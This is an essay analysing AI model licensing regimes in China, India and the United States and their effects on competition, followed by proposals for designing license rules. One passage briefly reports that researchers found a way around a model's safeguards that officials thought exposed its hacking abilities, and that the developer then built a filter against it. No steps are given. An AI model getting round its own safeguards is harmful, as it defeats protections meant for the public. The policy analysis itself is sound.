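Three governments have already asked AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, which provides more direct evidence about AI than the licensing of banks, brokers and radio stations. China has required permission for public chatbots since 2023, and India asked for it for two weeks in 2024. The United States kept two leading companies' best models off the open market for part of June and July 2026, while denying that it licenses AI models.

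### What China requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to companies offering services that generate text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot.

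China's "filing" process is in effect a licensing system for releasing models to the public, because the CAC can turn an applicant down and a company that skips the process breaks the rules. The provider tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data and safeguards. Officials put their own questions to the model before the national office makes the final decision. Local offices have ordered services that skipped the process to shut down.

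A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a provider to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The 31 risks do not include biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that motivate most American proposals.

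China's rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use models without offering them to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without permission. Since 2024, a company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model has been able to register the app with a provincial office, which is quicker than seeking approval.

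The rules set no deadline for the whole process, and Chinese lawyers usually tell clients to expect several months. Although pass marks are published, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for reasons that weren't very clear. It asked other companies what to change and, after months, passed on its second attempt.

The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These totals count services, not developers, and include many assistants that banks, hospitals and local companies built for narrow purposes.

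### Whether new Chinese companies still entered

The CAC cleared the first companies at the end of August 2023. They included Baidu and ByteDance, but also the start-ups MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. Moonshot AI, which started in March 2023, opened its Kimi chatbot to everyone that November. DeepSeek started a few weeks before the rules took effect. By 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were publishing some of the strongest open-weight models in the world.

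China required a license before release and still produced several serious new developers, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the entrenchment claim. It is weaker evidence that the license did no harm. China had no established chatbot companies in 2023, so everyone applied at about the same time. Baidu had shown its Ernie Bot in March but couldn't open it to the general public until August 31, so the largest applicant waited along with the start-ups.

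The Chinese entrants also faced no licensed competition at home from OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their products in mainland China and don't have CAC approval. A license that keeps foreign incumbents out can help domestic entrants, but an American license would protect the domestic incumbents that American entrants have to challenge.

The exemptions probably mattered too. DeepSeek could train its models, publish the weights and find users abroad even if the CAC didn't approve its chatbot. Legislators can therefore learn little from China's experience about a license to train. China's approval process is also a fairly cheap test of a model's outputs, and it requires nothing close to the security against foreign spies that a frontier license might require.

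Nobody can count the founders who never applied for approval. Baichuan later turned to medicine, but the license can't have been its main obstacle, because it had held an approval from the start. The CAC's discretion has caused clearer trouble for foreign companies. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China, during a trade dispute with the United States. If the dispute was the reason for the delay, the features' safety had little to do with it.

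### India's two weeks of asking for permission

On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms that they needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Ministers were angry about Google Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The advisory also required labels warning that a model's output might be wrong, and it gave platforms 15 days to report on what they had done. It didn't define "under-tested", describe a test or set a deadline for officials to reply.

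Start-ups objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI makes AI tools for farmers, wrote that the advisory had left him demotivated about bringing the technology to Indian agriculture. On March 4 the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. But the advisory contained no such exemption, and lawyers doubted it was legally binding. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission.

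India's requirement lasted only two weeks, far too short to affect competition, so it is mainly evidence about politics. Start-ups defeated it because it seemed to apply to thousands of them immediately. A frontier license with a high threshold would apply to almost none of today's start-ups, so organized opposition would probably be much weaker, even if the license did more to protect incumbents.

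### The American order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and some American officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A draft order in May would have let developers give the government a model up to 90 days before sharing it with trusted partners. The White House canceled the signing after an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both develop advanced models, so at least two large developers opposed this review instead of asking for it.

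President Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that cut the 90 days to 30. Under the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The partners get the model after the government's 30 days, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

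Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves officials free to use other legal powers, and a later section expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports and used it ten days after the order.

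### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners in a program called Project Glasswing. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

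Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said they thought the method unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, and they accused Anthropic of not taking their concerns seriously. Several sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving any details, and that it had never refused to fix a problem.

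Anthropic's own tests suggest that the danger was small. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If so, the directive removed one product from sale while its competitors still offered the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no specific reasons to weigh against it.

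The government lifted the controls in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government approved Mythos for a set of American organizations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for exporting or transferring either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again on July 1.

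For 18 days, Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access to its models without official permission. This was a licensing requirement in the strict sense, so Lutnick's wording can be taken literally, although Congress had never passed a licensing law for AI.

### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners instead, Axios reported on June 25 in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of government to test and approve it first. OpenAI agreed. Officials would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*,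 but TechSpot couldn't establish what made a customer eligible.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

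The model became generally available on July 9. OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official disputed this, telling Mitchell that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions. Both accounts may accurately describe the same meetings, because an official can regard a favorable test result as advice while a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product regards it as permission.

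The government's role soon extended to the restricted versions of these models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a July 17 CNBC report that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, now needed the administration's approval. The labs had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House again called participation voluntary.

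### The unpublished framework

The voluntary review procedure that the June order called for was ready in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though an official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Officials presented the final version at a meeting on August 4. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory, as Mitchell found.

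The known details come from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but Mitchell reports that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Several kinds of officials would take part, with no single agency in charge.

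Because the limit covers employees, a month's restriction might slow work on the next model as well as sales of this one, since developers use their newest models to write code and do research. The limit also has a safety reason, as Nolan points out that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' private use of unreleased models. The effect on competition depends on how much a company relies on one model. An incumbent could switch its staff to a strong older model, while a new developer might have nothing comparable.

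### Releases after August

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after the framework was ready. Organizations in the Daybreak program got the model first, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests because it thought Astra might reach the highest level of hacking risk in its safety policy. It limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

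Astra's release looks much more like a company's decision than GPT-5.6's did, because Axios described no government order or request to delay Astra. Officials may still have influenced who received it first, since they reportedly approved Daybreak's partners in July. Some of the wait for any powerful model comes from the developer's own caution, and a fair estimate of the delay caused by government review would exclude it.

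The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of the month, six large companies signed the accord on audits and internal controls described earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and describes the result as self-regulation. The accord didn't replace the framework with public rules for approving a model.

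Releases from October to early December are harder to interpret. A developer could have submitted a closed model for 30 days without announcing it, so a launch without visible trouble might mean that no review took place or that one went smoothly. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, isn't evidence either way because it is an open-weight model, which the framework excludes.

### Why critics call it licensing

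When Trump signed the June 2 order, Dean Ball called it an involuntary licensing system in disguise. On June 26, after the government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved that description right. A major problem, in Ball's view, was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a license, including the administration, which didn't seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release.

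*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches the same conclusion. In it, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a license, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner relies heavily on the order of events. OpenAI accepted a supposedly voluntary request two weeks after the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market, so he argues that the controls worked as a threat to every later developer.

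Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. He objects that the current power has no clear basis in statute and no public rules. He also fears favoritism, noting that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. He gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

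The administration argues that the order creates no licensing power, that companies choose whether to submit their models, and that Anthropic brought the export controls on itself by responding badly to a security problem. Axios' source also denied that the GPT-5.6 request reflected a stricter approach, saying that models of that caliber simply needed adequate safeguards. This is a reasonable explanation of why officials acted, but it doesn't address what a company could have done if it disagreed.

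The charge that the system is a license fits June and July better than the months that followed. Anthropic needed an actual license for foreign access. OpenAI received only a request. Nothing public suggests that releasing GPT-5.6 anyway would have broken a law, but the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic. Since August, the case for calling the system a license has rested on those events and on a document that the public can't read. Ball's and Conner's interpretation would be much stronger if a company had declined a review and then suffered for it, but no such case is publicly known.

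### Who lost time, and who gained it

The interruptions are the best-documented effect on competition.

| Model | Restriction | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off the market from June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, approved US organizations | Unavailable from June 12 to June 26 | 14 days |
| Mythos 5, other partners | Still waiting on June 30 | More than 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited to selected partners from June 26 to July 9 | 13 days |

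Fable's 19 days are about 16 percent of the four months that GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's flagship, close to the delay assumed in the earlier worked cases. The actual loss was surely smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its older models. Its revenue figures for the end of July show no obvious lasting damage.

The two restrictions partly offset each other. Without them, Fable would have been on general sale for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived. It actually had 11, three in June and eight in July. Anthropic therefore lost six days of its head start over OpenAI, even though its best general model was unavailable for 19. If the government had restricted only Anthropic, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on June 26 as planned, Fable's head start would have been three days, and OpenAI would have been the only one of the two selling its newest model until July 1.

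For most of June, though, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 without competition from Fable. Google and the makers of open-weight models had the same advantage, and from June 26 they also benefited from the limits on GPT-5.6. They must have won some business that would otherwise have gone to the two leaders. Nobody has published figures showing how much, or whether those customers stayed.

The selected partners got access to the restricted models before their competitors did. Early access lets a bank or software company find its own security flaws sooner, and it might also help a cybersecurity company develop a better product. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned in June that choosing partners could create tiers of companies, with the favored ones getting the most capable models first, and this has happened. The size of the advantage is unknown, and most of it presumably disappears once everyone has access,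 unless a partner used the weeks of early access to win long contracts.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners, and all three also develop AI models. They could study a competitor's strongest hacking model, while a start-up without an invitation could not. Including them is good for safety because they run much of the world's software. But if the government must approve the list of partners, a start-up that Anthropic would have accepted also has to satisfy officials.

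### What unknown rules could mean for an entrant

Most claims about the effects on entrants are still predictions. Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model is covered, since the NSA's criteria are classified. The developer can ask the NSA, but that is awkward, especially for a foreign entrant whose own government may not want it to give the agency an unreleased model. In China, a start-up at least knows the official pass marks.

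Industry sources expect some companies to stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A company that stayed out could then lose sales even if no one had refused it permission. No published figures show this happening. Customers would need to know which models the government had reviewed, and the secrecy around the review makes that less likely.

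Investors would also struggle to estimate the chance of approval, which the entry condition depends on, because they haven't seen the rules and officials say the two apparent decisions weren't actually decisions. If investors assume the worst, an entrant can lose its funding even though it might easily have passed the review.

The leading companies could deal with this uncertainty by talking to officials and putting more people on safeguards, but a company with 50 employees could do very little of this. By June Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). After the export controls, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and another source told FOX Business that the two sides held virtual meetings every day. Anthropic had already doubled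 the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch.

Anthropic also promised the government dedicated research teams, staff to help with tests and a large allocation of computing power. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure is, and has invited more companies to join. Such a scale could help an entrant by giving officials a less arbitrary reason to act. But the other commitments, which an incumbent made to placate the government, will become a barrier to entry if officials begin to expect them from every applicant.

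Some newer companies have access as well as the incumbents. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that Reflection AI, a much newer developer, attended a White House briefing on the planned order. The August framework probably won't cover companies with less advanced models, so most entrants would fall outside it until they have nearly caught up.

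### Why the leaders were stopped first

In 2026 the government stopped the market leaders, and followers had a few weeks of easier competition. This runs contrary to the entrenchment claim, which is that incumbents will get through a licensing system while entrants get stuck. It is roughly what a safety rule should do if the leaders have the most dangerous models. Similarly, the first medical device of a new kind waited longer for approval than its imitators.

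No entrant went through the process, so the incumbents' experience can't be compared with an entrant's. Anthropic and OpenAI were both back on the market in under three weeks, and in the meantime they had older products to sell and direct access to cabinet members. OpenAI had discussed its release with officials in advance and got a limited preview, while Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department, lost its models overnight. The two companies may have been treated differently because Fable was already on sale when officials became worried and GPT-5.6 was not. Their relations with the administration could also explain the difference, in which case either an incumbent or an entrant might suffer next, depending on how well it got along with officials.

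## Writing license rules that limit entrenchment

A legislature that requires a license can still make it easier or harder for new companies to get one. The table shows how three changes to the rules would affect the expected margins of the two companies in the earlier worked cases:

| Rule ($ million) | Large entrant | Small entrant |
|---|---|---|
| License as first described | 105 | −13.75 |
| License cost capped at 2 percent of development cost | 105 | 5.25 |
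| Delay cut by half | 217.5 | −8.1 |
| Half of refusals decided before development | 155 | −11.25 |
| All three changes | 267.5 | 13.4 |
| No license | 500 | 25 |

A shorter review helps the large company most, while the small company enters the market only if its fixed cost falls. Even with all three changes, each company keeps only a little over half the margin it would have if no license were required.

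### Published criteria

Published criteria save applicants from guessing what officials want. They seem to have worked for medical devices, where approval times fell after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidelines.

In September 2026, more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish its AI review framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In their letter, they accepted that officials may need to keep some parts secret for national security, but not the standards and requirements (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

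Publishing the licensing tests makes them a weaker check on safety, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. The licensing authority can avoid most of this problem by publishing the pass mark and what an applicant must show, but keeping the test questions secret.

Writing criteria worth publishing is harder. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes approving frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. The FAA's rules for large passenger aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions, including that a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. For rocket launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. Salvador doubts that anyone can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

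Vague criteria would leave officials nearly as much discretion as secret ones. The authority could narrow that discretion over time by publishing its reasons for each decision, with dangerous details removed, so that later applicants learn what it has accepted.

### Deadlines and what happens when officials miss them

A deadline protects an entrant only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. A 1938 US drug statute used automatic approval, letting a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days.

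In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time this restarted the 60-day limit on the FDA's review. The delay kept the drug off the American market until the danger became known. Entrants in banking and cryptocurrency complain when licensing regulators restart the clock this way, but in this case it prevented a disaster. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required the FDA's explicit approval.

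When an agency is slow to decide, a limited license might be better than automatic approval or refusal. It would allow the company to serve a small number of vetted customers until officials decide, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Automatic approval is a poor default for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and automatic refusal penalizes the applicant for the agency's delay. If the large entrant earned a fifth of its normal profit during the review, its expected margin would rise from $105 million to $150 million. The safety risk would depend on how well the company vetted those customers.

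Deadlines can also work without a default. The FDA has collected fees from drug companies since 1992 and promised to meet review targets in return. Salvador reports that the median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, though some of that fall came before the fees. But a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers sometimes hurried, so a shorter deadline needs more staff.

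### Staged licenses

A company that spends $1 billion on a model and is then refused permission to release it loses nearly all of that money. Under a staged license, like the one Britain introduced for new banks, the company faces some of the risk of refusal before it spends the money.

Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator first authorizes training, after checking the planned model, its expected abilities and the developer's security. While the model trains, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements and a test for each one. The developer runs the tests after training, and the regulator checks the results before allowing release.

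If half of the refusals came before training, the large entrant would have a one in twenty chance of avoiding spending $1 billion on a model it can't sell, an average saving of $50 million. Passing the early stage could also help the company raise money, as with the FDIC's contingent authorization for new banks.

Officials who have authorized a billion-dollar training run may find it awkward to refuse approval for the finished model. Different staff could make the final decision, and the statute could specify that permission to train is not evidence that the finished model is safe. Licensing in stages also adds a wait before training, so it helps only if the first decision is quick.

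### Scaled fees and public testing

Fixed costs keep small entrants out. The FDA charged about $4 million in 2024 to review a new drug that needed clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Salvador would use part of the fees from AI developers to subsidize small and new developers.

Scaled fees needn't weaken safety if every applicant takes the same tests, but they make the agency depend on its largest payers. At the FDA, fees already cover about half of the $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. A lower filing fee also does little for an applicant that spends most of its money on tests and staff.

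Public funding for the tests themselves would help more, and it would also remove the evaluator's reason to please the developer. The Commerce Department's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test frontier models with public money, though neither can block a release.

An underfunded agency puts safety at risk if it tests badly or makes everyone wait. Salvador cites figures showing that about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9 percent of all people with doctorates. The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 employees, but Salvador expects an AI regulator to need far fewer because it would have only a few applications at a time.

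The tests also need computing power, which an entrant may have to rent from a competitor. In *Antimonopoly & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman propose a government cloud service that would compete with the private ones. Their reasons go beyond licensing, but an entrant could run its license tests there.

### A choice of evaluators

If only one body can test a model, an applicant has no alternative when that body is slow or unfair. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would set the results it wanted and authorize several private regulators. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of them, and the regulators would compete to achieve those results more cheaply.

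Salvador doubts that a handful of developers could support a market of private regulators, a concern Hadfield and Clark raised themselves. A private regulator would also have little reason to share what it learned, and could go out of business. Developers would have to trust these small companies with models that foreign governments want to steal.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a voluntary alternative to licensing, in which developers that meet a private body's standards get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But an entrant that couldn't afford certification would be exposed to lawsuits that its certified competitors were protected from.

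Europe has long let medical device makers choose among private certifiers, and has had problems with certifiers being too lenient and too few. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The European Union then tightened its rules. When they took effect in 2021, only about 20 certifiers had authorization, and manufacturers faced long queues.

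If a licensing law allows several evaluators, assigning them to applicants at random and paying them from a central fund may help keep them honest. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement with pollution auditors at some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those auditors reported more truthfully than the ones factories hired themselves, and the factories they audited polluted less. Random assignment takes away the applicant's choice of evaluator, but the law could restore some of it by giving an applicant a second evaluator if the first one missed a deadline.

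### Companies already in the market

If companies that already sell models get licenses automatically, only their challengers have to meet the licensing requirements. An AI law would probably still need to let existing companies keep operating while they apply, as New York's cryptocurrency rule did.

The temporary permission should end on a fixed date and cover only models already on sale, so that an incumbent's next model faces the same test as an entrant's first. A dangerous model could stay on the market until that date, so the authority should examine the riskiest models first instead of taking applications in the order they arrive, which would favor the companies with the most lawyers.

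When Congress required drugs to be effective as well as safe in 1962, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products it had approved since 1938 and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. This shows that a regulator can test incumbents' products after approving them. But the review took about two decades, and companies could keep selling many of the drugs in the meantime.

### Appeal to a court

A right of appeal protects applicants against favoritism and arbitrary refusals, and it matters more if the rules are vague. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. An appeal is possible only if the authority gives written reasons that a court can compare with the statute.

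Federal appeals often take most of a year, by which time a newer model may have replaced the one in dispute. An ordinary appeal therefore helps later applicants more than the company that wins it. To help an entrant, the law would need to provide a quick review by officials who hadn't made the original decision, followed by a court hearing within weeks.

A judge might also release a dangerous model by misjudging technical or classified evidence. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly think that, in antitrust cases, agencies understand new technology better than courts do. The law could keep a model off the market during the appeal if the authority had found a risk of catastrophe.

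Drug companies rarely sue the FDA over a refusal, partly because they will need its approval again. AI developers would have the same reason not to appeal, so a small number of appeals wouldn't show that applicants were satisfied.

### How "Certified Safe" treats competition

Salvador sorts the problems of an approval scheme into shallow, blurry and deep ones, and classes the burden on small and new companies as shallow. Salvador accepts that experienced applicants tend to get faster approvals and provide less evidence, and that some small companies couldn't afford the process. But the scheme would cover only the largest training runs, so Salvador expects few small applicants, and thinks subsidies and extra help from the regulator would solve the problem for entrants. Salvador also notes that investors valued Elon Musk's xAI at $24 billion very early in its life.

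Salvador considers regulatory delay, by contrast, a deep problem because no developer's lead lasts longer than a year. This seems right, but it makes the other rating look too optimistic. Salvador discusses delay mainly as a threat to America's lead over China, but in the worked cases it is also the largest cost to a big entrant. Subsidies can pay for a start-up's tests and lawyers, but they can't restore the months when it had nothing to sell.

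The number of applicants may not stay small either. Salvador cites a 2024 forecast that training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 operations, which then cost over $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Salvador proposes letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold, or adding tiers with lighter duties for smaller models. Either approach could ease the burden on entrants, at least until they began to catch up with the leaders.

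### License conditions that could increase competition

A licensing authority can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that licensing rules could require model developers to offer fair prices and equal access. Under an equal-access condition, a start-up that builds a coding tool on OpenAI's model would pay the same published price as OpenAI's own coding business.

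Antitrust law generally doesn't require this. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that AT&T was charging rival internet providers high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale.

Equal access is hard to enforce, because a regulator has to examine prices and service in detail, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. The published version of *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* favors separating business lines instead, because a regulator then only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business. The precedent is a 1906 law that stopped railroads from carrying goods made by companies they had a stake in. For AI, the most useful separation would be between cloud computing and the businesses that depend on it, so that entrants wouldn't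 have to rent chips from a competitor. But cloud companies have also invested in challengers, including Anthropic, and a strict separation could cut off that money.

A common technical interface would be easier to require. It would address lock-in directly by letting customers send the same request to different companies' models without rewriting their software, much as phone customers can keep their number when they change companies. The hospital in the earlier example would still have to retest its software, but would have less to rewrite.

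License conditions that require equal access can conflict with safety. A developer may have good reason to give its strongest hacking tools only to vetted customers, so the rule needs an exception. The developer could then use the exception to refuse rivals, but this would be harder if it had to publish its reasons for refusing customers.

Critics can object that such conditions allow a small group of licensed suppliers and then protect it. A regulator that promises suppliers a reasonable return has to worry when an entrant takes their best customers. Narechania and Sitaraman's 2023 draft includes an argument for limiting entry. Railroads competed to build expensive tracks, went bankrupt and merged. They thought entry limits might prevent similar waste among model developers, and they praised airline regulation for ending destructive competition.

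Airlines are a better example for the critics. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares until 1978, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become major airlines and approved none of them. Average inflation-adjusted fares fell substantially in the decades after Congress ended the controls. The published article leaves out both the airline example and the section on licensing.

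Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek matched or beat American companies with a fraction of their resources. An official trying to prevent wasteful investment might well have denied DeepSeek a license. License conditions that help customers leave a supplier therefore seem safer than conditions that regulate its prices. A cap on the number of licenses would undo the benefit of either kind of condition.

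### Disclosure, registration and liability

A legislature should also ask whether a weaker rule would be enough. The answer depends on how much entry each rule deters and how much harm it can stop before a model's release.

| Rule | Entry it deters | Harm it can stop before release |
|---|---|---|
| License | The most, through cost, delay and risk of refusal | Any danger that the tests detect |
| Disclosure | Little, mainly through the cost of reports | None directly, though publicity may change a developer's mind |
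| Registration | Almost none | None unless officials also have the power to stop a release |
| Liability | Depends on the company's assets and insurance | Only what the developer prevents for fear of paying damages |

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure, but Salvador considers both disclosure and registration too weak for the dangers of frontier AI. That criticism is fair if officials cannot act on the information they receive. But a law could require developers to give 30 days' notice of a release and let officials stop it if there is evidence of serious danger. This would delay an entrant by a known amount, though like any power to stop a release, it would fail if officials overlooked the danger.

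Liability lets an entrant release its model at once. Salvador objects that negligence would be hard to prove in court when nobody fully understands the technology, and that following the industry's usual practice might protect a developer even when better safeguards existed. The damage could also exceed what the company owns. A start-up with $500 million in assets that caused $100 billion in damage could pay for only half a percent of it.

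Liability is easier on poor entrants than on rich incumbents, which is good for entry but bad for safety. Compulsory insurance would make start-ups take the risk more seriously, but an insurer could then keep a start-up off the market by refusing to cover it.

### Why a license is hard to repeal

New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937, and each one needs a permit called a medallion. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock explained why schemes like this survive even when they no longer seem to benefit the people they protect. Taxi medallions were his main illustration, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*.

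If a limit on taxis lets each medallion owner earn an extra $50,000 a year, buyers who want a 5 percent return will pay $1 million for a medallion. The original owner gets the $1 million, and the buyer earns only an ordinary return on it. Abolishing the limit would cost the buyer $1 million, so the buyer will fight hard to keep it despite never having gained from it.

In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) thought New York could no longer deregulate its taxis because this would wipe out drivers' savings. Kay also doubted that a gradual phase-out would work, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value.

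The city hadn't opened the taxi market to more competition, but Uber and other ride-hailing companies did by using cars that didn't need medallions. The average medallion price fell from a peak of $1.32 million in 2014 to $79,106 in May 2021, according to Daus in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. It was still only about $115,000 in October 2025 (AutoMarketplace, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, 2025).

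Competition was only one cause of the crash in medallion prices. Rosenthal's New York Times investigation traced much of the damage to industry leaders who had pushed prices up and drawn drivers into the market. One driver who made about $30,000 a year signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *OFS Annual Report 2024* records that a city program had secured $473 million in debt relief for 2,042 owners by the end of 2024, or about $232,000 each.

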